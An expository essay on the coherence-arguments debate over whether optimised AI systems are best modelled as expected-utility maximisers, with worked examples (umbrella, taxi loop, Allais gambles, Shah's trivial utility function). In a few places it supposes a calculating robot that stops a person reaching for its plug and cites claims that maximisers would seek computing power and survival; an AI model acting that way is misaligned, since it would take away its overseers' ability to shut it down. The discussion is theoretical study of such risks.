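# When an optimised system is best modelled as an expected-utility maximiser

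## What it means to say that a system maximises expected utility

Expected utility theory is a mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. It gives each outcome of an action a number, called its utility, and ranks actions by their average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Philosophers mostly treat the theory as advice on how to choose. Economists have long used it to predict how people do choose, and more recently people who study the risks of advanced AI have used it to predict what very capable machines would do. But anyone free to pick the utilities can make the theory fit any behaviour, which is a problem when using it for prediction.

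Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, illustrates the difficulty with two machines, a chess program and a robot that only twitches. Both maximise a utility function, but describing them that way helps predict only the chess program. Someone could predict the program's next move by working through its source code on paper, but in most situations it is far quicker to assume that the program is trying to win and look for a good move. The robot perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever its twitches in fact bring about and 0 to every other possible outcome. But nobody can specify that function without already knowing how the robot will twitch, so it is useless for prediction, and the simple rule "it twitches again" does better.

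### Outcomes, lotteries and utilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the arithmetic with a walker, here called Ann, who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. An outcome is a way things might turn out that she cares about for its own sake. The three outcomes here are that she ends up dry with her hands free, dry but carrying an umbrella, or wet. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and the probabilities add up to one. If the chance of rain is 60%, leaving the umbrella at home is a lottery with a 0.6 chance of being wet and a 0.4 chance of being dry with her hands free. Taking the umbrella is also a lottery, with a probability of 1 that she is dry but carrying an umbrella.

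A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the chooser ranks higher. The expected utility of an act A is then

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of o, and P_A(o) is the probability of o if the chooser does A. An expected-utility maximiser is a system that picks the act with the highest such sum, or that behaves as if it did.

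The encyclopedia works through the example twice, with different utilities. Suppose the other set belongs to a second walker, Ben, who faces the same weather.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of dry and free | 10 | 8 |
| Utility of dry and encumbered | 5 | 4 |
| Utility of wet | 0 | 2 |
| Expected utility of taking the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 |

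Ann takes the umbrella and Ben leaves it, although they rank the three outcomes in the same order. They choose differently because the middle outcome lies halfway between the worst and the best for Ann, but only a third of the way up for Ben. Ann will go without an umbrella once the chance of dry weather exceeds one half, and Ben once it exceeds one third. A utility function therefore represents the relative distances between outcomes as well as their order. Adding 100 to all of Ann's utilities, or doubling them, would leave her threshold unchanged, so the absolute size of the numbers does not affect her choice.

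Ann's threshold is a simple example of a policy, a rule that specifies what a system would do in every situation, including those it never meets. An observer who watches her for a month sees what she does in only a few of those situations. If the chance of dry weather was below a third or above a half on every day of that month, Ann and Ben would make identical choices, and the observer could not tell who had which utility function. A claim that a system maximises a given utility function is usually a claim about its whole policy, based on a much smaller record of its choices.

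### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The example started with utilities and derived the choices from them. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern started instead with a chooser's preferences between lotteries and asked when a utility function exists that reproduces them. They answered with four conditions, or axioms. *VNM Theorem*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the later debate, lists them as completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence.

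Completeness requires that the chooser, given any two lotteries, either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that a chooser who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. Continuity requires that if the chooser prefers A to B and B to C, the chooser is indifferent between B and some mixture of A and C. Independence requires that a possibility shared by both options has no effect on which one the chooser prefers. For example, if Ann prefers taking the umbrella to leaving it, she must also prefer a coin toss between taking the umbrella and staying at home to a coin toss between leaving the umbrella and staying at home.

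When a chooser's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the chooser prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function satisfies the axioms.

The proof is simple when there are finitely many outcomes. The worst outcome is assigned utility 0 and the best utility 1. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees a probability p at which the chooser is indifferent between that outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. That p is the outcome's utility. The encumbered walk has utility 1/2 for Ann and 1/3 for Ben. Independence then lets us replace every outcome in a complicated lottery with its equivalent gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single overall chance of the best outcome.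 That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and a chooser who obeys the axioms chooses the lottery where it is larger. Leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.4 to both walkers, which is less than Ann's 1/2 and more than Ben's 1/3.

The theorem gives a compact way to write down a chooser's preferences. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, and a full record would need an entry for each. If the preferences are transitive, a ranked list of the ten outcomes is enough. Lotteries over those outcomes make infinitely many pairs, but ten numbers, one for each outcome, are enough to determine the preference in every pair.

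The theorem leaves open which numbers go with which outcomes. A walker who most wants to be soaked can satisfy the axioms as easily as Ann. The theorem also does not describe any mechanism inside the chooser. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, several philosophers have objected that being representable by a probability function and a utility function is different from having them. One theorist can represent a person as maximising expected utility with beliefs that obey the laws of probability, while another can represent the same person as failing to maximise it, with beliefs that break those laws. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) conclude that decision theory needs a firmer foundation than theorems of this kind. A defender can stipulate that having certain utilities just means having the matching preferences, but must then explain why the expected-utility representation is more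 useful than its alternatives, which it plainly is not for the twitching robot.

### Acting as if, and calculating

A chooser can fit the model without representing any utilities internally. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator with $100 million to spend and a single aim, to save as many lives as possible. Training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and saves an expected 100 lives, or $100 per life. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives, or about $33,000 per life. A liver transplant for one child costs $1 million. If Robert spends well, he will act as if he had a fixed price for a life, taking every option below that price and refusing every option above it (leaving aside options too large for the remaining budget). If no single price fits his decisions, he could have saved more people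 with the same money.

Robert may nonetheless find the idea of a price per life repugnant and never think of one. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and meets none in between. Then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well, and there is no fact about which is his. The reference article *Decision Theory* makes the general point that rational choosers "merely act as if" they maximise expected utility. On this reading, the theory is a standard for assessing the results of a decision procedure, whatever that procedure is.

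At the other extreme is a program with a utility function written into its code, which calculates the expected utility of each available action and takes the action with the highest. Whether a system does this calculation can matter a lot for how it behaves in unfamiliar situations. Fernandez says that the twitching robot does not want to twitch. Suppose it is a random number generator wired to some motors, and a second robot works out which movements will make its further twitching most probable. The two might ordinarily look alike, but when somebody reaches for the plug, the random one keeps twitching until the power goes, while the calculating one has a reason to stop the person. Evolution or training could also produce a machine that guards its plug by reflex, without calculating, and the expected-utility model might predict that machine very well.

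### States and histories

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an outcome for the utility function. An outcome could be a state, which is how the world is at one time, or a history, which is the whole sequence of observations and actions. In chess, a function over states could score the final position as won, drawn or lost, regardless of how the players reached it. A function over histories could give extra credit for a game in which White moved only knights.

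A utility function over histories is much more flexible than one over states. Suppose a toy world has three possible states, and a system in it chooses between two actions at each of ten steps. A utility function over states consists of three numbers. A function over histories can assign a different number to each of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences of actions. Or suppose Ann walks home to fetch her umbrella, walks home again to put it back, and sets out an hour late without it. The two trips were a mistake if her utility function is over states and she prefers being early to being late, but a function over histories could rank this sequence of trips highest.

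A utility function defined only over states can leave out things that people care about, such as whether a trophy was won honestly or by cheating. The distinction between states and histories is not sharp, however, because the past usually leaves traces, such as a memory or a log entry, and a full description of the present state would include them. Since a function over states is often too narrow and a function over histories is too loose, anyone who claims that a system maximises utility needs to specify which outcomes the claim covers.

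### Optimised things and optimisers

An optimised system is one shaped by a process that kept what scored well, such as evolution, training or design. An optimiser searches among options and picks one by some criterion. A bottle cap is optimised, because engineers kept the shapes that sealed, but it isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search among options. A chess program is usually both, because people improved it over many versions and it searches through possible moves while it plays.

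Fernandez mentions bottle caps as things that nobody models as expected-utility maximisers, because there are better ways to predict them. If we describe a cap as a tight-fitting disc, we can predict that it will keep the liquid in, and also what will happen if somebody bends it. Saying that the cap wants to keep the liquid in gives us only the first prediction. A commenter on Fernandez's post argued that a robot built to twitch serves its purpose admirably, and so does the cap. Both do serve their maker's purpose, but neither has a policy that adjusts its means when circumstances change. A chess program does have such a policy, which is why we can predict its behaviour so well by assuming that it is trying to win.

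Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a page from an online encyclopedia project to which Yudkowsky contributed, starts from how a system came about. It argues that strong and general enough optimisation will leave no inconsistency that a human could predict. Fernandez's criterion concerns what a system is now, and counts it as an optimisation process when modelling it as one is the more efficient way to predict it. Inferring the best model of a system from its origin requires the further premise that a system produced by optimisation is best modelled as an optimiser, and the bottle cap shows that this is sometimes false.

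### The debate and its three questions

Yudkowsky wrote his case for expected utility for Arbital in 2017 and reposted it on LessWrong in May 2019. In between, on 3 December 2018 according to LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments*, the AI-safety researcher Rohin Shah published a reply to this line of thought. He argued that every behaviour maximises some utility function, so maximising one cannot show that a system has goals. Fernandez answered Shah in 2019. Katja Grace disagreed with Shah on different grounds in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), and a post titled "There are no coherence theorems" followed in February 2023. The debate resumed in 2026, when a critic of Shah's argument objected that training which grades later outcomes would eliminate any preference for running in circles. A defender replied that this supplies the premise Shah had found missing,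 namely that the system cares about outcomes.

The participants have often been answering different questions. The first is whether some utility function fits the system's behaviour. The second is whether the expected-utility model predicts that behaviour better, or more concisely, than other models. The third is what else to expect of a system if the model does predict it better or more concisely. Shah's argument is about fit, and Fernandez calls it "technically sound" before turning to prediction, so both can be right. Fernandez also claims that most systems best modelled as maximisers will seek computing power and try to survive. That claim needs a separate argument. For example, a player can predict a chess program's moves very well by assuming that it will choose moves that help it win, yet have no reason to think it will resist being closed.

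## The view that optimisation removes visible inconsistency

Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that a system whose choices fit no single utility function will, in some situations, do something that leaves it plainly worse off than another option would have. He says strong, general optimisation tends to eliminate such behaviour wherever a better alternative is easy to find, so someone who knows only that a system is highly optimised should not expect to be able to name an inconsistency it will show. Writers in this debate call a system coherent when its choices fit a single utility function and a single set of probabilities, and they call an option dominated when another is at least as good in every respect and better in some.

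### The $150 taxi loop

Suppose a woman in Berkeley prefers San Francisco to Berkeley and will pay $50 for a taxi there. Once in San Francisco she prefers San Jose and will pay $50 to reach it, and from San Jose she will pay $50 to go to Berkeley. After three rides she is back where she started with $150 less. If she starts with $1,000 and keeps going, she runs out of money after twenty rides.

No way of valuing the three cities fits these choices. San Francisco would have to be worth at least $50 more to her than Berkeley, San Jose at least $50 more than San Francisco, and Berkeley at least $50 more than San Jose. Added up, these differences would make Berkeley worth at least $150 more to her than itself.

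We can't conclude from her preferences among the cities alone that the trip was a mistake, since she preferred each destination to the place she was leaving. Yudkowsky reaches that conclusion by assuming that she also has a consistent preference for money, or for something money can buy. Staying in Berkeley would have left her in the same city and $150 richer, so it dominates the trip. He credits an earlier version of the example to Steve Omohundro. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009) treats a system as exploited when it gives up resources and gains nothing it values in return.

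### The Allais gambles and the two-cent switch

The other example is a simplified version of a paradox named after the economist Maurice Allais. It uses two pairs of gambles.

| Gamble | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1B | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| 2A | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 2B | 91% | 0% | 9% |

Most people offered the first pair choose 1A, the certain $1 million. Most people offered the second pair choose 2B, presumably because 9% and 10% look similar and $5 million is much more than $1 million.

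Either choice is reasonable alone, but no utility function over the prizes allows both. Let the utility of nothing be 0, and call the utilities of $1 million and $5 million a and b. Choosing 1A over 1B requires

a > 0.9b.

Choosing 2B over 2A requires 0.09b > 0.1a, and multiplying both sides by ten gives

0.9b > a.

The two conditions contradict each other for any a and b. The contradiction also shows up when different people answer the two questions. If a group is split at random into two halves that are alike, and 60% of one half choose 1A while 60% of the other choose 2B, then at least 20% of the group would make both choices.

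Yudkowsky shows how this inconsistency can lose money, using two ten-sided dice that together produce a number from 00 to 99. Gamble 2A pays $1 million on 90 to 99, and gamble 2B pays $5 million on 91 to 99. A switch, initially set to A, determines whether the player gets 2A or 2B. She prefers 2B, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. The first die, for the tens digit, comes up 9. A now gives a certain $1 million and B gives a 90% chance of $5 million, which are the same as gambles 1A and 1B. She prefers 1A, so she pays another penny to move the switch back.

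She would have done better to leave the switch alone, however the dice fell. Nine times in ten the first die is not a 9, and she has paid a penny for a gamble that pays nothing either way. One time in ten she gets her million but has paid two cents. Her average loss is 1.1 cents.

She could avoid the loss by planning ahead. If she foresees that she will want to switch back, she can keep both pennies, or pay the first and commit to not paying the second. Her behaviour in the game would then fit a utility function, though she might still give the original answers if offered each pair separately. So the pressure to stop wasting pennies can change what she does with the switch without removing the inconsistency in her preferences.

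Yudkowsky presents the two examples as instances of a general result that any chooser who fits no utility function and set of probabilities will somewhere behave in a self-defeating way. The philosopher Adam Bales disputes this. Riley Harris, summarising Bales's paper, splits the case for expected utility into three claims, all of which Bales argues against: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict systems that maximise it. One of his objections concerns the continuity axiom, which requires that a small enough risk of a terrible outcome not be worth a penny to avoid. A system that always pays the penny, however small the risk, violates this axiom. Its spending may look odd, but each penny buys a real reduction in risk. No series of trades leaves it with a certain loss, so optimisation has nothing as clear as the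 taxi fare to remove. Philosophers also disagree about whether the argument covers incomplete preferences.

### How optimisation would remove the losses

The second step does not require anyone to know the theorems or classify the behaviour as irrational, because the optimiser responds to a particular loss. The woman in the taxi may notice that her money is disappearing and stop. If the traveller is an AI, its programmers may notice first, because they do not want to pay for circular rides. A training process that rewards a system for keeping money will strengthen whatever makes it stay put, and natural selection will favour a creature that does not burn energy going round in circles.

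The optimisation has to be strong enough to find the better behaviour and general enough to cover this type of loss. Yudkowsky accepts that a process might be powerful enough to produce a very capable system and yet be certain to miss one particular inconsistency. That inconsistency would last only if the system's own efforts at self-improvement missed it too.

The fix must also cost less than the losses it prevents. A loop that loses $150 every day costs about $55,000 a year, which is more than many fixes cost. A single loss of two cents would hardly justify a minute's work. A system could therefore keep any number of inconsistencies that rarely cost it much, and some that never cost it anything.

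### What an observer cannot predict

No real system could remove every inconsistency, because full coherence takes too much computation. Yudkowsky gives the example of a mathematical theorem A and a lemma B that helps to prove it. By the laws of probability, A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. Suppose someone asks a system how likely A is, and it answers 30%. They then ask how likely it is that A and B are both true. The mention of B suggests a proof, so the system answers 60%. It has only thought further, without learning anything new about the outside world, but anyone who wrote down both answers would see that they break the rule.

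Two weaker claims survive this objection. The first is that a highly optimised system will strictly obey some standard of rationality designed for limited reasoners, including rules for being uncertain about mathematics. Yudkowsky finds this plausible but admits a large gap, since nobody can say what the standard is. The second is that people won't be able to predict any specific, large inconsistency in the system. If a person can work out with little effort that the system will go round in a circle, so can the system, and if the resulting loss is large enough for the person to care about, it is large enough to be worth avoiding. He recommends resting any practical conclusions on the second claim.

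This claim is easy to overstate, because an observer can have good reason to expect inconsistencies in a system without being able to identify any of them. A club player may be certain that a chess program makes mistakes and still be unable to name a position in which it will make one. Similarly, if an observer lists a thousand possible inconsistencies and gives each a 1% chance of being present, she should expect about ten to be present even though each one is probably absent.

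Yudkowsky's last step, which he calls implicit, is that we should reason about the system as if it were coherent when we can't predict any particular inconsistency. He knew of no relevant case where this would fail, but allowed that there might be one. Treating the system as coherent would give the observer with the list her best guess about any single choice, but it would mislead her if she needed to know how much the system wastes in total, or whether an opponent who tried all thousand possibilities would find a weakness.

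### Powerful systems that escape the pressure

The argument applies to highly optimised systems, and a powerful system may not be one. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* gives two reasons to expect that it will be. The practical ways of building a powerful system mostly involve a lot of optimisation, and a system that became powerful without it would probably optimise itself. Both reasons must fail for a system to be an exception. The page's example is a system that somebody makes powerful by running known algorithms on an enormous amount of computing power, and then prevents from modifying itself or building other agents.

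In a forum discussion, one participant reported that Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that such powerful systems will have been through strong, general optimisation. The Arbital page words the claim as a probability, but neither GreaterWrong's copy nor LessWrong's copy, by Yudkowsky and alexei (2015), gives a number, so the figure rests on the participant's report. It would also apply only to this one premise. Someone who accepted it and was 80% sure that highly optimised systems look coherent would get a 60% chance that a given powerful system is both highly optimised and coherent-looking.

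The number is also hard to interpret without a definition of "highly optimised". Another participant would have put the probability above 95%, reasoning that nobody stumbles on a powerful agent at random, but thought the page's own exception should count as highly optimised. Known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's algorithm for finding the shortest route through a network, are often the product of a great deal of optimisation. Neural network training is also hard to classify. The training algorithm may be well known and the computing power enormous, but the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's behaviour to improve a score.

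Yudkowsky lists other ways the expectation could fail. Some highly optimised minds probably depart from the usual rules of probability and choice, simply because so many designs are possible. There could also be a better theory of decision that nobody has discovered. He adds that this wouldn't by itself let us predict an inconsistency, since we would have to know the better theory, and it would have to lead to something like the taxi loop. He concludes that forecasts about advanced AI shouldn't depict it as visibly incoherent, but he also warns developers against relying on coherence for a system's safety unless they have other safeguards.

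### Katja Grace's force towards coherence

Grace claims less than Yudkowsky. She argues that incoherence creates an incentive to change, which makes some behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee any. She describes three ways this incentive could act: a system may reform its own preferences, the people or selection processes that produce systems may favour coherent ones, and coherent systems may have a competitive advantage over incoherent ones.

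Most of her discussion concerns self-reform, and her main example is a shopping assistant. The assistant offers to buy its owner a gym membership at $5 a week, then agrees to an upgrade that adds morning classes and raises the price to $7. It then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week, $1 more than the basic membership, and can't attend the morning classes.

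An observer could invent a utility function that this sequence maximises, for example by supposing that the assistant enjoys agreeing to things. But if the assistant actually wants its owner to have a gym membership, preferably a better one, and more money, and it weighs these inconsistently from one comparison to the next, then it is wasting something it values. That gives it a reason to change, which the invented utility function would hide. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Only the second couple is likely to drive off, once they settle their argument.

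A system's makers can push it to change even when the system itself has no reason to. Grace imagines a buyer that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. This is coherent, since a red ball on a Tuesday may be a different good. But if the buyer's owner would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and the buyer pays $15 for one on the owner's behalf because it is Tuesday, the two together have done worse than they could have, so the owner has a reason to alter the buyer.

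The essay *Agency and Coherence* describes competition in a hypothetical population of replicators with randomly assigned reflexes for changing their surroundings. Some change one situation into a second, the second into a third, and the third back into the first. If each change uses energy, these replicators will have less left for copying themselves, whether or not they have preferences. Grace likewise expects competition to favour consistency about the resources a system needs to survive, even in systems that have nothing like preferences.

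Her follow-up page, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), gives roughly four conditions for self-reform. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely loss must be large enough to matter to it, the prospect of loss must motivate it to become coherent, and it must be able to alter its own preferences. The taxi passenger might fail any of these, even the third. She has lost $150, but she has also had three rides that she considered worth the fare, so she could conclude that losing the money was fine. Her preferences don't determine whether she should give up the judgement that the rides were worth the fare or the judgement that losing the money was bad.

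Even a passenger who wants to stop losing money has easier options than sorting out her preferences, such as adopting a rule against taking three taxis in a day. One reader of Grace's post made the general point that a narrow fix may remove a particular loss, and with it much of the pressure to make deeper changes.

Grace also expects reform to make systems more goal-directed, by which she roughly means that their behaviour looks intuitively aimed at something, for example because it is similar across situations and tends to accumulate resources. A system that trades a red ball for anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to start pursuing a particular sequence of trades for its own sake, or to start twitching. A system that stops working against itself will also pursue its existing aims more strongly. She offers these as plausible hypotheses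 and does not test them.

She leaves open how strong the force is. Hundreds of thousands of years of evolution have not made people coherent, as their answers to the Allais gambles show. This is some evidence that the force is weak, but it is less informative about machines, which may be much easier to reform than people. Evolution may also have favoured some apparent incoherence, such as hypocrisy in social animals. On her follow-up page, she allows that the force may be so weak that it is often irrelevant.

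### Richard Ngo's reply

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had already sided broadly with Shah in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), although he later said he was no longer confident in the two definitions he used there. He replied to Grace that the main gap is the lack of an account of what it means for a real system to be a coherent maximiser, which a stronger argument about probabilities would not fill. If we infer a system's preferences from its behaviour, every system qualifies. Grace avoids this by appealing to preferences inside the system, but she suggests that such a preference would be a tendency to act in favour of certain outcomes across many circumstances, which is again a fact about behaviour.

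Ngo compared utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when the points reach zero. Health points clearly have something to do with real health, and one could prove theorems about them within the game, but they would be little help to someone designing an artificial liver, who needs to understand cells and metabolism. Another participant objected that a theorem showing doctors how to rank patients by health points would be a great advance, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that it might help with ranking patients, but he worried about people who use utilities to reason about how to design an advanced AI, when they need to understand the concepts, instincts and desires that make up its goals.

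His objection is strongest against the idea that a system will reform itself, because that idea depends on there being a fact about what the system really prefers. It is weaker against the other two routes. An owner who sees $150 disappear on taxis can fix or replace the system, and a competitor can take its customers, without any theory of its preferences. But these routes act on losses that matter to the owner or affect survival, which may not be losses by the system's own standards.

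### What the optimiser has to penalise

Suppose two companies train delivery robots that start out with a habit of driving round the loop from Berkeley. One company scores its robots on the money they have left at the end of the day. Each lap lowers the score by $150, so training will tend to remove the habit, and an observer who knows the scoring rule should not predict the loop. The other company pays the fares from a separate budget and scores its robots only on whether they are in Berkeley at midnight. A robot that gets back in time receives full marks however many laps it has done, so even strong optimisation on that score gives no reason to expect the loop to disappear, unless the robot has some other reason to save money.

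One reader of Ngo's 2019 post proposed building this condition into the definition of an outcome. Two histories would count as different outcomes only if some optimisation process in our world is likely to care about the difference. No such process is likely to care which random sequence of twitches a robot makes, so all those sequences would count as the same outcome, and no utility function could single out the one the robot produces. The claim that optimised systems look coherent would then rule out some behaviour. Ngo replied that the claim would also depend on empirical facts about what the builders of such systems care about, and that once those facts are known, the coherence argument adds little.

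The view lets an observer who knows what quantity the optimiser scores rule out cycles that waste that quantity, including cycles nobody has thought to check for. But the observer still can't tell what will replace those cycles. Reversing any one of the passenger's three preferences is enough to break the taxi loop, but where she ends up depends on which one she reverses. Her favourite city becomes Berkeley if she reverses her preference for San Francisco over Berkeley, San Francisco if she reverses her preference for San Jose over San Francisco, and San Jose if she reverses her preference for Berkeley over San Jose.

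## The view that every behaviour maximises some utility function

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows how to write down a utility function that any given system maximises perfectly. So the coherence view rules out any behaviour only when the observer also knows what the optimiser scores.

Shah objects to the inference that because people should expect to see no inconsistency in a very intelligent AI, they should model it as an expected-utility maximiser, which many people think is a dangerous kind of system. He accepts that the AI would look like an expected-utility maximiser, but argues that everything else does too. He treats the claim that people are likely to build goal-directed systems as a separate argument and leaves it for another post.

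### Building the function from the policy

Let h be the history so far and a an action. Shah defines

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The system collects this amount at every step. It takes two lines to prove that the policy is optimal:

1. No step can add more than 1, so no policy can score more than T over T steps.
2. The policy scores 1 at every step, so it scores T.

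A policy that departs from this one even once scores at most T − 1. Chance events in the environment make no difference, because the original policy scores 1 at every step whatever happens. If the run never ends, the totals are infinite unless later steps count for less. If each step counts for 90% of the one before, the highest possible total is 10, and the policy reaches it.

Any behaviour maximises a trivial utility function that gives 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to anything else. For example, a vending machine that swallows every third coin maximises a function that gives 1 for swallowing the third coin and 0 for returning it. One reader of Shah's post had been calling this the Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function, after the story of a man who fires at a barn and then paints a target round the holes.

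The construction is older than Shah's post, and someone who had co-written an earlier paper using it pointed out a gap in his version. If a system's own actions can end the run, the system can follow its policy exactly and still fail to maximise U. Suppose a cleaning robot's policy, in a world that could last ten steps, is to clean for two steps and switch itself off at the third. The policy also prescribes more cleaning if the robot is still on after that. A robot that follows this policy scores 1 for each of its three steps, or 3 in total. A second robot that cleans for two steps but stays on at the third scores nothing for that step, but it can then score 1 for each of the next seven by cleaning, which gives it 9.

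We can fix this by giving 0 at every step after the system first departs from the policy. The robot that stays on then scores 2, and the one that switches off scores 3. In general, a system that first departs at step k finishes with a score of k − 1, while a system that follows the policy has scored at least k by that step. Shah replied that he had assumed a world that never ends, where either version works.

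### Why the axioms do not exclude it

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem allows any behaviour to count as maximising some utility function, even though its four axioms look demanding. Continuity and independence are about preferences between lotteries. In a deterministic world that the system can predict, each course of action leads to one history for certain, so those two axioms don't constrain its behaviour. Completeness holds as long as the system always does something when it has to choose. Transitivity can also be satisfied, because an observer who sees the system bring about one history can rank that history first and all the others equal second, and this ranking contains no cycles.

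Shah later turned this into a test for anyone who thinks the theorem shows that advanced AI is dangerous. An AI that would be dangerous in our world would presumably also be dangerous in a deterministic world it could predict perfectly. In that world, the theorem only requires that if the AI picks A over B and B over C, it also picks A over C. This requirement doesn't imply that the AI would take over the world, so any argument that it would needs another premise.

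Philosophers had already met the same problem in people. James Dreier discusses a defence against the charge of intransitive preferences that he calls fine individuation, which counts two outcomes as different whenever their circumstances differ. The taxi passenger who keeps paying to go round the Bay Area can use this defence. She chose San Francisco over Berkeley, San Jose over San Francisco, and Berkeley over San Jose. If "San Francisco when I could have had Berkeley" and "San Francisco when I could have had San Jose" are different outcomes, her three choices involve six outcomes, and each appears in only one choice, so her preferences can't link into a chain that forms a loop.

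Those six outcomes make fifteen pairs, but she can face a choice between only three of them. For example, nobody can offer her a choice between San Francisco with Berkeley as the alternative and San Francisco with San Jose as the alternative, because the offer would change what the alternative was. If her preferences are inconsistent, the inconsistency must involve at least one of the other twelve pairs, so her choices could not reveal it. Dreier therefore warns that individuating outcomes this finely threatens to make the axioms trivial.

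The same move makes the usual answers to the Allais gambles consistent with maximising expected utility. People usually choose a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million, but a 9% chance of $5 million over a 10% chance of $1 million. Suppose that winning nothing is worse after turning down a certain million. Give that outcome a utility of −1, winning nothing otherwise a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1, and $5 million a utility of 1.2. The certain million then has an expected utility of 1, and the gamble against it has 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.98. In the second pair, the 9% chance of $5 million has an expected utility of 0.108, and the 10% chance of $1 million has 0.1. People do feel regret, so this description may be accurate, but the same utilities would fit these choices even if the person making them felt none.

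Dreier's solution is to ask people whether they were drawing such distinctions. If a passenger says that San Francisco is San Francisco, however she came to choose it, her preferences are inconsistent by her own account. Shah took this as roughly an admission that behaviour alone can't show an inconsistency. Grace similarly appeals to the preferences an AI system actually has, which works if somebody can find out what they are. We can start by asking a person, but if we asked a machine, we would need some way of checking its answer against what goes on inside it.

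### Beliefs as well as goals

Shah's function can be used to attribute goals to the system, but it specifies little about the system's beliefs. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves a related theorem that covers both goals and beliefs. The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it and asking what it would be rational for it to do. The paper treats a system as a process that takes inputs and produces outputs, possibly with some randomness, and defines what it means to interpret such a process as having states that combine something like belief with something like desire.

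McGregor and colleagues show that every system has an interpretation of this kind, though it may be trivial. They also show that such an interpretation can uniquely identify a system if and only if the system is deterministic.

Expected-utility arithmetic shows why randomness makes the difference. Suppose a drinks machine has one button, which produces tea 70% of the time and coffee 30% of the time. If that mixture has the highest expected utility, tea and coffee must have equal utility, since otherwise the machine would do better by always serving the drink with higher utility. But if they have equal utility, a machine that serves each half of the time does just as well. A utility function can therefore make the 70:30 machine optimal, but not uniquely optimal. If a machine always serves tea, however, assigning a utility of 1 to tea and 0 to coffee makes its behaviour uniquely optimal.

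The theorem does distinguish some systems from others, but it puts a wind-up clock in the same class as a deterministic chess program, so talk of beliefs and goals does not mark off a special class of agents. Requiring the beliefs to change rationally as evidence comes in does not help. McGregor and colleagues define a form of Bayesian updating for these mixed states, and show that if we place no limits on a system's cognition, we can always credit it with beliefs that update in this way.

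### A circle that burns fuel

One of the most common replies to Shah is that he allowed the wrong type of utility function. Several readers thought the coherence arguments were only ever meant for utility functions over states of the world at a given time. Yudkowsky's taxi example fits this reading, since it is about cities and money, which are features of such states.

Suppose a delivery cart travels on one-way roads from depot A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. Each move burns one unit of fuel, and waiting burns none. The cart starts at A with nine units and keeps circling until the tank is empty.

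| Moves made | Place | Fuel left | Fuel left after going there directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | B | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | C | 4 | 7 |
| 9 | A | 0 | 9 |

Suppose first that utility depends only on where the cart ends up and how much fuel is left, and that more fuel is better. From the third move on, the cart could always have reached the same place with at least three more units of fuel left. This holds whatever values we give the three depots, so circling is dominated.

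Utility can also be defined over histories, with one point for each move round the circle and none for anything else. Nine units of fuel allow at most nine moves, and the cart makes nine, so no policy can score higher.

The circling cart also maximises some utility functions that don't depend on its whole history. A function of place and time can give a point for being at B at time 1, at C at time 2, at A at time 3, and so on, and the cart collects every point. If the cart has an odometer, a function over states can rank higher readings above lower ones. So restricting utility functions to states rules out the circling cart only if we also leave the clock and the odometer out of the state.

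The first result also depended on the assumption that more fuel is better. If a mechanic needs the tank empty before he can repair it, less fuel is better, and driving in circles is a sensible way to use it up. More simply, as Richard Ngo notes in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, a utility function that gives every state the same number makes every policy optimal, including driving in circles. Ngo doubts that a very capable AI would be indifferent to most of the effects of its actions, so we could exclude functions with too much indifference, but we would need to decide where to set the limit.

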